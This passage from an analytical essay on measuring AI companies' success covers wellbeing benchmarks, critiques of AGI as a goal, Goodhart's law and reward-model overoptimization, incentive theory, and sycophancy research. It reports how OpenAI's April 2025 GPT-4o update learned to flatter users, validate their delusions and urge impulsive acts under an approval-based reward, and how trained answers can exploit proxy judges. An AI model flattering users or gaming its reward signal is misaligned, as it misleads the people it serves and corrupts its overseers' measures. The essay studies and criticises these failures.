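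The first version had 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters had fixed answers, and many of these questions came from existing exams in subjects such as medicine and philosophy. The others asked for advice, for example on what to do after damaging a neighbour's property. Another AI model, playing an expert in each dimension, scored the advice against a list of yes-or-no criteria.

Each model gets three scores per dimension: one for questions with fixed answers, one for its advice on that dimension, and one for advice on other subjects that the judge considers relevant to the dimension, such as an answer about retirement savings that suggests talking to one's family. Hilliard and colleagues combine the three scores with a geometric mean, then combine the seven dimensions the same way.

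To find the geometric mean of two numbers, multiply them and take the square root. A model that scores 90 on health and 10 on relationships has an ordinary average of 50:

(90 + 10) / 2 = 50

Its geometric mean is only 30:

√(90 × 10) = √900 = 30

The geometric mean is meant to stop excellent advice on one subject from offsetting terrible advice on another. But the penalty for one low score weakens as the number of dimensions grows. A model that scored 90 on six dimensions and 10 on the seventh would have a geometric mean of about 66, compared with an ordinary average of 79. The penalty for moderate losses is even smaller. If the clinics used the geometric mean on the nurses' scores, the overall gain would be 0.19 points instead of 0.20, which would still hide the damage to relationships.

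Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, with 72 out of 100, and a small version of Llama scored lowest, with 44. None reached 90, the threshold they set for strong support of flourishing, though they admit that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Models averaged 81 on finances and 35 on faith.

The faith dimension has a large effect on the results. o3 scored 43 on it, and without that dimension its overall score would have been 78. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a route to flourishing, like work or education, rather than one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith because many people consider it essential and because surveys by the Barna Group, which studies religion, link it to doing well in other parts of life.

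The benchmark also gives the same minimum score to a harmful answer and to one that avoids the question, so a model that declines to advise on a serious medical problem can score as low as one that gives dangerous advice. More importantly, it measures the quality of answers, not what happens to the people who read them. Hilliard and colleagues say finding out whether people flourish would require following them over time.

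### How a new version raised the scores

Gloo later cut the test to 807 questions and increased the share that ask for advice. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3's score rose from 72 to 84. Since the model was the same, the rise probably has more to do with the test than with o3. The 12-point rise is as large as the gap between o3 and models in the middle of the table in 2025.

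Skytland and colleagues also created a Christian version with the same questions but different criteria and judges. In one example, a user has been hurt by a friend and wants advice on forgiving them. An answer that recommends forgiveness as a way to heal, along with journaling and therapy, does well on the general version, but to do well on the Christian one it should also bring in Scripture, prayer and God's grace. The average score of 20 models fell from 78 to 61 under the Christian criteria, with a drop of 31 points on faith but only 5 on health.

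The most recent results are in Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), published in June, which covers 36 models. The top models on the general version, all from OpenAI, scored 83 or 84. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.2 tied for the highest score on the Christian version, with 78.

Some of the changes since the previous round are hard to explain. GPT-5.1's accuracy on the character questions with fixed answers fell from 83% to 37%, although Gloo had not changed the test. GPT-5.2 scored 66 on the Christian version in the December results from Skytland and colleagues and 78 in June, but Gloo left the model out of its comparison of models tested both times. Gloo also says it can't control changes to the AI models it uses as judges. A developer could easily mistake changes like these for progress.

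### Other tests and standards

ImpactBench, launched in October 2026 by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several universities, tests longer conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes 809 measures of whether a model's behaviour supports or undermines people's wellbeing. The researchers ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models and had another model judge the results. Human experts reviewed a selection of cases, and the majority agreed with the judge in 83.3% of them.

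The ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did especially badly at supporting users' own learning and skills. The best and worst models differed by 38.6 percentage points on avoiding harmful behaviour and by 15.9 on being helpful, so a test that scored only good advice would miss much of the difference. The rankings also depended on how the results were weighted. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish both detailed results and summary scores, so a school and a hospital can focus on different results.

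IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2020, recommends a process for assessing how an AI system affects wellbeing, without setting a pass mark. Developers consult users and other affected people, choose indicators from areas such as health, work, community and the environment, collect data, and use the results to improve the system. Its advantage over an AI benchmark is that the data can come from real people. But two developers can follow the same process and choose different indicators, so the standard is of little use for comparing their products.

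### Who decides what a good life is?

Critics can object that all of these measures impose one view of the good life on everyone. A monk who has given away all his possessions, for example, might score badly on finances without thinking that his life was going badly. Some evidence supports the objection. The character questions in the Flourishing AI Benchmark require models to judge behaviour by ordinary moral standards in the United States in 2020, and Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark may favour Western values. The 17-point fall under Christian criteria shows how much a score can depend on the judge's beliefs.

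Ruan replies that people can specify flourishing democratically. In her theory, communities would help choose the dimensions, weights and minimum levels, and could challenge them later. The measures would include people's own accounts of their lives and protect their freedom to live differently. She also argues that measures based on what people choose are not neutral, because they favour those who already have money and depend on institutions that shape people's wants. She thinks it is better to argue openly about values than to let a private company build them in quietly.

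Ruan is right that measuring success by revenue isn't neutral, because it also involves deciding whose wants count, and by how much. But this doesn't make any particular set of flourishing weights legitimate, and no public has yet chosen the weights for an AI company. It is unclear which public should choose them for OpenAI, whose products have more than a billion users in many countries. A majority could also vote for weights that treat a religious or ethnic minority badly, which is partly why Ruan wants independent reviewers, rights of appeal and protections for minorities.

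Some early projects try to involve the public. ImpactBench invites anyone to help decide what it measures, according to *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). But people who respond to an open invitation are unlikely to be typical of AI users, let alone of people who don't use AI. A randomly selected panel would be more representative.

The objection is also much stronger for some dimensions than for others. Nearly everyone wants to be healthy, have good relationships and be able to pay for food and housing. A company could measure whether its products help with these without first settling whether a good life requires faith, and it could let people decide how much each one matters.

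## The case against a single measure of success

Supporters of revenue, paid-work tests, consumer surplus and flourishing would each put their own kind of measure first. Other critics think no single measure should come first. They argue that the term AGI already contains value judgements, that any measure stops tracking benefit once a company pursues it hard enough, and that some standards, such as honesty, are limits that should not be traded against other goals.

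### The values inside "AGI"

Philosophers call a word like "healthy" or "cruel" a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates something. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue that "intelligent" is also a thick concept. When we call a person intelligent, we describe her abilities and also judge them worth having. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities matter, and this is a political and ethical decision even when engineers make it.

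They sort existing definitions by the choices behind them, including these:

| Choice | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks matter? | Work that people pay for | Other things people value as well |
| Do physical tasks count? | No | Yes, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen |
| Does it matter how the system works? | No, only results count | Yes, it should think somewhat as people do |
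| Whose ability is the standard? | One person's | That of a company or a whole society |
| Is choosing good goals part of intelligence? | No, only skill at reaching a given goal | Yes, including the ability to question a goal |

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed the coffee test. GPT-6 Astra has no body, so it could not attempt the test, but it might do very well under a definition of AGI limited to work on a computer. More testing of Astra would not settle which definition is better.

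In 2023 Morris and colleagues tried to avoid such judgements by proposing only a shared vocabulary. They suggested ranking AI systems by level, as engineers rank self-driving cars, to help people compare models, assess risks and measure progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that the best vocabulary for one of these purposes may not suit another. Someone worried about human extinction would probably group systems differently from someone worried about biased hiring. Morris and colleagues also left out physical tasks without explaining why.

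This argument works against anyone who claims to have a neutral definition, but it doesn't show that measurement is impossible. Health is a thick concept too, and doctors still measure blood pressure. Likewise, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on freelance projects is a fact, even to someone who thinks they are the wrong thing to test.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) goes further and asks researchers to give up AGI as the field's overall aim. It describes six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse. One is the "goal lottery", in which money or luck makes a goal popular without good reasons for it. The paper's example is OpenAI's emphasis on economically valuable work. Another is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. A company that builds a scheduling system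 for hospitals has to decide early what a good schedule is, while one that builds a system for everything can release it first and work out later what would count as success.

They also doubt that the reported $100 billion definition of AGI would lead to the most useful products, especially for minorities. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that iPhones have earned Apple hundreds of billions of dollars without being AGI. He helped write a definition based on the abilities of a well-educated adult, but admits that its weights for different abilities are fairly arbitrary.

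In the 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that even a better definition of AGI would not stop the word from encouraging hype, because "intelligence" and "generality" seem to promise help with almost anything. If the field must have one overall goal, they would choose supporting and benefiting human beings. Their demand for specific goals is more useful, because this overall goal, though better than AGI, is no more specific and is close to what OpenAI's Charter already promises.

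### What happens to a proxy under pressure

Goodhart's law can apply to any proxy, but the damage depends on the kind of error the proxy contains. Suppose a company scores thousands of possible products and releases those with the highest scores. Each score is the product's true benefit plus an error that has nothing to do with the benefit:

score = benefit + error

Scores, benefits and errors are all measured from their averages, so an average product scores 0. If benefit and error both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

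expected benefit = score × *V*_benefit / (*V*_benefit + *V*_error)

where each *V* is a variance, a measure of how widely the values spread. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this formula to describe errors in AI training. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A product that scores 10 then has an expected benefit of 5, and the other 5 is error. The company's best-scoring products will usually disappoint it, but it is still right to prefer higher scores.

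The result is very different if huge errors are more common than huge benefits. The table compares normal errors with heavy-tailed ones, which take extreme values much more often. The heavy-tailed errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. Benefit follows a normal distribution in both cases, and all the distributions are scaled to have a variance of 1.

| Score | Expected benefit with normal errors | Expected benefit with heavy-tailed errors |
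|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

Up to a score of about 3, the proxy with heavy-tailed errors works at least as well as the other. Beyond that, a higher score means less benefit, and a product that scores 20 is barely better than average. Errors above 10 occur in about one in 5,000 products, while benefits above 10 practically never occur, so a huge score is nearly always due to a huge error. For example, if the score is the number of downloads, an app might score very high because a celebrity mentioned it.

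*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. If the error is independent of the benefit and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the benefit does, the expected benefit falls back to the average as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the benefit has no upper limit, the expected benefit keeps rising.

A company could easily miss the difference, because the overall correlation between score and benefit is 0.71 in both columns. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates that even with a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from particular distributions, so they are a warning rather than a general rule.

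Readers of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online post that led to the paper by Kwa and colleagues, objected that real errors are seldom independent of benefit. One added that ending up with average benefit wastes effort but is hardly a catastrophe. Both points are fair, but when errors are not independent of benefit, the outcome can be much worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimated how addictive its content was. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the correlation between estimated and true satisfaction was 0.8. The version with the highest estimate scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539.

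Something similar happens in AI training. Gao and colleagues used one AI model to stand in for human judges and trained others to imitate its preferences. When they optimised answers to score well with the imitations, the original judge's scores for those answers rose at first and then fell. Independent normal errors can't cause such a fall. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to answers unlike any the imitations were trained on. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a system may learn to write far too much. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two such imitation judges looked mostly light-tailed, so heavy tails are not the only danger. A proxy also failed in a real product, the GPT-4o update described in a later section.

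Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that when human feedback is the limiting factor, the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would increase that improvement by only about 41%.

All this supports using several measures, but it doesn't rule out combining them. If a company averages four scores whose errors are normally distributed, independent and equally large, the variance of the error falls to a quarter of that for a single score. A product with an average score of 10 then has an expected benefit of 8, compared with 5 for a product with a single score of 10. Averaging helps much less if the errors have a common cause, such as a chatbot's flattery, which might raise people's satisfaction, trust and reported wellbeing all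 at once.

### Bonuses and unmeasured work

Measures also change how people spend their time. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In the paper's model, this happens even though workers enjoy their jobs up to a point and don't cheat.

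Suppose an AI company asks an engineer to win new users and to look for hidden dangers, and only the first is easy to count. On a fixed salary, she willingly works ten hours a day and divides her time as the company asks. The value of her work is the hours she spends on one task multiplied by the hours she spends on the other. She spends five hours on each, so the value is 25. If the company instead pays her a bonus for new users, she spends all her time on that, and the value falls to zero even if she works twelve hours.

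In this case, a fixed salary is best. The assumptions are strong, since an hour of either task costs her the same effort and neither task is worth anything without the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also have a more general formula. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, it simplifies to

best bonus = *v*₁ − *d* × *v*₂

Here *v*₁ is the value of an extra hour of measured work, *v*₂ is the value of an extra hour of unmeasured work, and *d* is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If an hour spent winning users is worth $100, an hour of safety work is worth $150, and *d* is one half, the best bonus is $25 an hour rather than $100. But if winning users makes safety work easier, perhaps because users' complaints expose dangers, *d* is negative and the bonus should be more than $100. The model therefore counts against strong rewards only where measured work displaces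 valuable unmeasured work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom found a pattern in fast food that fits the model. McDonald's and Burger King franchise owners paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, so they gained a lot from selling more. Managers of chain-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to the chain. The pattern is suggestive, but the chains may have had other reasons for these arrangements.

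The model also implies that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An AI company could do this by paying its safety staff fixed salaries and giving them no responsibility for growth. This would not help with the chief executive, who is responsible for both safety and growth.

### Limits that benefits cannot buy

Holmstrom and Milgrom note that employers often use rules instead of bonuses when they can't judge performance well. For example, a company that can't reliably measure honesty can still forbid its staff to lie to customers.

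There is also a moral case for limits. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning that they restrict how anyone may pursue a goal and are not part of the goal. Suppose an AI health service hides a drug's side effects from 10,000 patients so that more of them will take it, and this prevents 20 strokes. If a measure counts each lie as a finite harm, enough prevented strokes will always justify the lies. A patient who believes she had a right to know can reject the whole calculation. Nozick also rejected minimising the total number of rights violations, because this would allow a company to violate one person's rights to prevent two violations elsewhere.

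Some proposals for better measurement blur the distinction between checking a company's conduct and scoring its overall success. Krikorian, in *Redefining Success*, suggests tracking privacy through simple figures such as the number of data breaches. This count is a good way to check whether a company protects privacy. But if it goes into an overall score, the company can make up for leaking medical records by doing well on something else.

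The argument for limits is strong for deliberate wrongs but much weaker for accidents. A company can always keep a rule against deliberately deceiving users. But a chatbot with a billion users will sometimes tell them something false, so a rule that no user may ever get a false answer would forbid every release. The company has to decide what probability of accidental harm is acceptable, which is again a trade-off. Limits can also conflict, as when a chatbot can protect someone from a violent user only by revealing that user's private messages. Limits also can't rank two projects that both respect them.

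### Goals by field

Most of these critics would replace the pursuit of AGI with more concrete aims. Marcus wants the industry to focus on specialised tools for science, medicine and education. Many researchers seem sympathetic. Tech Policy Press' *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* reports that 77% of experts polled by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence preferred designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to pursuing AGI directly. These experts may still disagree about what balance is acceptable.

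A goal such as fewer diagnostic errors is far easier to check than benefit to humanity, but it still needs more than one indicator. Suppose a hospital's doctors examine 10,000 scans a year, miss 30 cancers and raise 400 false alarms. With an AI system, they miss 20 cancers and raise 700 false alarms. Total errors rise from 430 to 720, yet many patients would prefer the AI system because fewer cancers are missed. Reporting missed cancers and false alarms separately makes this trade-off clear.

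Krikorian proposes indicators for society as a whole, including lives saved through AI healthcare and reductions in carbon emissions and poverty. He would also count harms, such as jobs lost to automation and deepfake videos in circulation. He would not consider a factory system a complete success if it raised efficiency but put people out of work and increased inequality.

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that the people whom AI affects should have a say in choosing the indicators, for example through citizens' assemblies, in which small groups of ordinary people debate an issue. They don't think it is enough for experts to publish their value judgements, because most people lack the technical knowledge to work out what a different judgement would have changed.

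A study of groups that managed local forests in India and Nepal found that women used the forests most, but rules such as one member per household kept many of them out of the groups. Excluding them made the groups less fair and less effective. This is good evidence that participation can improve decisions as well as make them more legitimate. But villagers who share a forest know it well, and it is less certain that an assembly could learn enough about a system with a billion users.

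### Choosing which results to report

A company with many indicators can advertise the ones that make it look good. Suppose a product has no effect on any of 20 indicators, and each has an independent 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one appears to improve is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

If OpenAI had fixed its list of tests in advance, nobody would have had to wonder about Astra's missing GDPval score.

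Krikorian hopes that companies will compete to raise a "Responsible AI score" and suggests that Congress could combine many sources of data into a national index. Either would make it harder to pick favourable results, but each would still be a single measure, with the problems of choosing weights and of Goodhart's law.

A better solution is to keep the indicators separate. In the 2025 paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise AI researchers for not clearly distinguishing tests of a hypothesis stated in advance from open-ended exploration. Companies could apply the same distinction by naming their indicators before a release and publishing all the results afterwards. If outsiders collected the data, this would largely solve the problem of companies choosing indicators that flatter them, although companies may not agree unless a regulator or a large customer insists.

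### Deciding whether to release

Separate indicators still leave the developer with a decision to make. If it puts the hospital's AI system on sale, it accepts 300 more false alarms in return for 10 fewer missed cancers. That treats one missed cancer as at least as bad as 30 false alarms, whether or not anyone has written that down. Jensen's point that a manager can't maximise two things at once applies however many indicators there are.

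But the company doesn't need one formula for every decision. Without using any weights, it can reject any option that breaks a limit or is worse than another option on every indicator. For the remaining options, a panel of patients and doctors can discuss whether finding 10 cancers justifies 300 false alarms. This question is much easier than how much health is worth compared with friendship or income. The company also doesn't have to pursue the panel's answer as a target for years, which reduces the risk from Goodhart's law.

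The critics are therefore right that an AGI project should not have one number as its permanent target, though somebody must still make trade-offs, as their opponents argue. The critics have more difficulty comparing whole projects. If one company's models have helped to cure more diseases and another's have put fewer people out of work, the indicators alone can't determine which company has been more successful, and people with different values may reasonably rank them differently.

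## Does what users choose do them good?

Revenue, usage and consumer surplus rest on the assumption that people choose what benefits them. Often they do, especially when they can test what they are buying. But a woman who asks a chatbot whether she was right to stop speaking to her sister may never learn whether the answer was good, and she would probably rather hear that she was right. If she likes the answer and comes back, all three measures rise, even if she had no good reason to cut off her sister.

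Sycophancy is an AI system's habit of agreeing with users or telling them what they want to hear, whether or not that is warranted. In April 2025 OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT, withdrew it within days, and published a detailed account of how users' preferences had misled the company.

### The GPT-4o update

After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers to sample requests and scores them with several reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and user approval. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's final behaviour depends on which signals the company uses and how heavily it weights each.

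When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, it added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Such ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this change and others together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a man asks about his plan to put his savings into a doubtful business. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 with users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average:

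| Weight on users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 0.4 | 6.4 | 7.2 |

The answers and everyone's opinions of them are the same in both rows, but with the higher weight the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's own tests of the new model's behaviour and an A/B test generally looked good. In the A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI tracked their ratings and usage. Some of the experts who chat with each model before its release thought that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the experts' unease and released the model.

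OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said that some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

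The A/B test seems to have measured accurately whether people who tried the model liked it, and they did. OpenAI mistakenly treated this as evidence that the model was good for them, an ordinary case of Goodhart's law. The company has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

### Return visits as a goal

The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to find out what had happened inside the company, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) write in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that one of the first signs of trouble came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received many puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT.

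The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the investigation, reports that by then the share of users who came back each day or week had become a key measure of success. A version of the April update, labelled "HH" internally, did best in A/B tests because people returned more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but managers released it anyway.

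This conflicts with OpenAI's account, in which testers vaguely sensed that something was off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. If the newspaper's sources are right, OpenAI ignored a clear warning and deserves more of the blame. In both accounts, the user data supported the release.

The reporters found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including a teenager, Adam Raine, who took his own life. We can't tell from these cases how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, since some of these people might have become ill without it, and the reporters could not have found everyone. But engagement and return rates both rise when someone spends all night with a chatbot that confirms his delusions and then comes back.

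In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got done what they came to do. It added that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". The Decoder reports that two months later Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and that the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Users were not connecting emotionally with the latest model as well as they had with GPT-4o.

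Teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to more recent OpenAI figures reported in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average is some reassurance that most teenagers are not hooked, but it is little evidence of whether that time helps them. With millions of teenage users, even 1% using it for that long would be tens of thousands of people.

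Return visits are a better sign of benefit than time spent, because a useful tool can help people quickly. But OpenAI's argument for tracking return visits depends on the assumption that people come back for help rather than praise. Researchers have since tested this assumption in experiments.

### Being told you are right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed what users had done 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they are at fault. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

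They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version of the model that took their side or one that did not. Afterwards, people rated themselves and the AI on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Difference with the agreeable AI | Relative change |
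|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +1.03 | about +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | about −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +0.46 | about +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.61 | about +13% |

A company that looked only at the last two rows would release the agreeable version. The two experiments with written scenarios showed the same pattern, with larger effects on people's judgement. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after the AI had disagreed with them, compared with 50% after it had agreed.

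However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of flattery. The system instructions, which appear in the 2025 version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, told the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the half-point gap in willingness to make amends must come from people who felt condemned and became more contrite than they would have been without an AI. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

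It is also unclear how often the change was for the worse. In the written scenarios, the forum had judged the person to be at fault, but nobody had judged the 800 real conflicts, and the researchers chose ambiguous kinds of dispute. Some of those people had presumably done nothing wrong, and being a little less eager to apologise may have been an improvement for them.

The strongest evidence against user choice as a measure is that people described the agreeable version of the AI as objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the disagreeing one. Someone who knows that an AI is flattering her can decide whether the flattery is worth having, but these people seem to have thought they were getting an impartial opinion.

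### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, supplied the missing baseline: a neutral AI that gave several perspectives without taking sides. A second model removed any remaining praise from its answers. They ran five studies with 3,075 people in total.

In the longest study, 1,364 US adults joined one of four groups at random. Three groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, with an AI that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The fourth used no AI. By the usual standards of social science, the differences were small:

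- On a scale from 1 to 7, people with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social contacts at 5.51, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral one.
- They spent about as much time with other people.
- Their preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI was 0.37 points weaker.
- They were no less humble about their own opinions, and their mood was no different.

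The gap in satisfaction is 0.20 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers chose topics where flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect would probably be even smaller for someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes.

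Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic AI made people's friends look worse by comparison. People who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points better understood by the humans in their lives than by the AI. With the sycophantic AI, this gap was only 0.13 points, and the narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This explanation is plausible but less certain than the main result, because the researchers randomised which AI people used but not how understood they felt.

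The article does not compare the social satisfaction of the sycophantic group with that of the people who used no AI. The no-AI group completed only the first and last surveys, while the researchers followed the others every week. If the people without AI would have averaged 5.4, both chatbots improved their users' social lives, though the sycophantic one did so less, but if they would have averaged 5.9, both did harm. The study is good evidence about which kind of chatbot to build, but the missing comparison is a serious gap because it leaves open whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one.

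In a separate study, 500 people each talked briefly with all three AIs, without knowing which was which, and picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

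In another of the five studies, people rated emotional support and validation as much more important when they came from someone close than from an AI. So what people said they wanted from a chatbot differed from what most of them picked after trying one, and neither is obviously the better guide to what is good for them. A lonely man who feels understood by a chatbot every evening may reasonably accept slightly less satisfying lunches with his colleagues. The experiments give some reason to doubt that users choose what benefits them, but they found too little harm in typical users to show that such choices are usually mistakes.

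### Products that people use and wish away

People can also choose correctly, each for herself, and all end up worse off. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found this pattern in social media. More than 1,000 US college students stated how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and what they would pay, or need, for everyone taking part at their university to give it up together. They had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers planned to make some of the offers for real. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same economists, gives the averages:

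| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| A user quits alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
| A user quits while others are asked to quit too | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| Everyone quits, as valued by users | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |
| Everyone quits, as valued by users and non-users | would pay $43 | would pay $9 |

The same person can want $55 to leave TikTok and be willing to pay $24 for nobody on campus to have it. For example, an average user's wellbeing might be $100 when nobody on campus has TikTok. Once everyone else has it, her wellbeing is $21 if she stays off it, because she misses out on the jokes and the plans, and $76 if she joins. Joining is clearly right, since it gains her $55, but she is still $24 worse off than before TikTok arrived.

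The usual consumer surplus survey measures only the $55. Because it assumes everyone else keeps using the product, it counts relief from being left out as a benefit but omits the harm of being left out. For 1,000 such users, it would show a gain of $55,000 from a product that had left them $24,000 worse off.

The result is not equally firm for both apps. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it on campus for the four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break rather than the end of TikTok. For Instagram, the average user would pay only $6. The students are also young and live close together, which probably makes missing out worse. As a check, the researchers asked about mapping apps, which have no social side, and only 5% wished those apps did not exist.

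Traps of this kind are hard to leave. Australia banned under-16s from major social media platforms in December 2025. *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans* found that about a quarter of 14- and 15-year-olds were complying four months later. Two months after that, compliance had fallen to about 5%. Teenagers said they would comply only once two-thirds of their peers did. Continued use of a product is therefore weak evidence that its users are glad it exists.

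### Is AI a trap as well?

The Stanford estimate that Americans gain $172 billion a year from generative AI comes from asking each person about giving it up while others keep using it. The true figure could be far lower or even negative if chatbots are like TikTok, but the estimate doesn't need correcting for this reason if they are like maps.

The nearest evidence comes from a study of US parents of teenagers, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (2025). Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues asked the parents what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60, depending on what share of other teenagers in their state used AI. As that share rose from 20% to 80%, the average amount they would pay increased by about $11, or more than 60%. The study has since appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, according to ECONtribute's *AI for homework*.

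The researchers told some of the parents about an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to AI later did nearly 20% worse on a test without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on their children's reasoning, but they were willing to pay just as much. They were also more likely to favour a ban, and 57% said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents. When asked why they allowed AI at home, parents who favoured a ban most often said they feared their child would fall behind.

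This closely resembles the social media result, but it does not show a trap. The students had put a price on removing TikTok, whereas parents did not put one on removing AI from every school, and telling a researcher that you would like a ban costs nothing. Without the warning, most parents did not want a ban. Only about half of the people who started the survey passed its comprehension test, so the results describe the more attentive respondents. Parents also choose for their children rather than for themselves.

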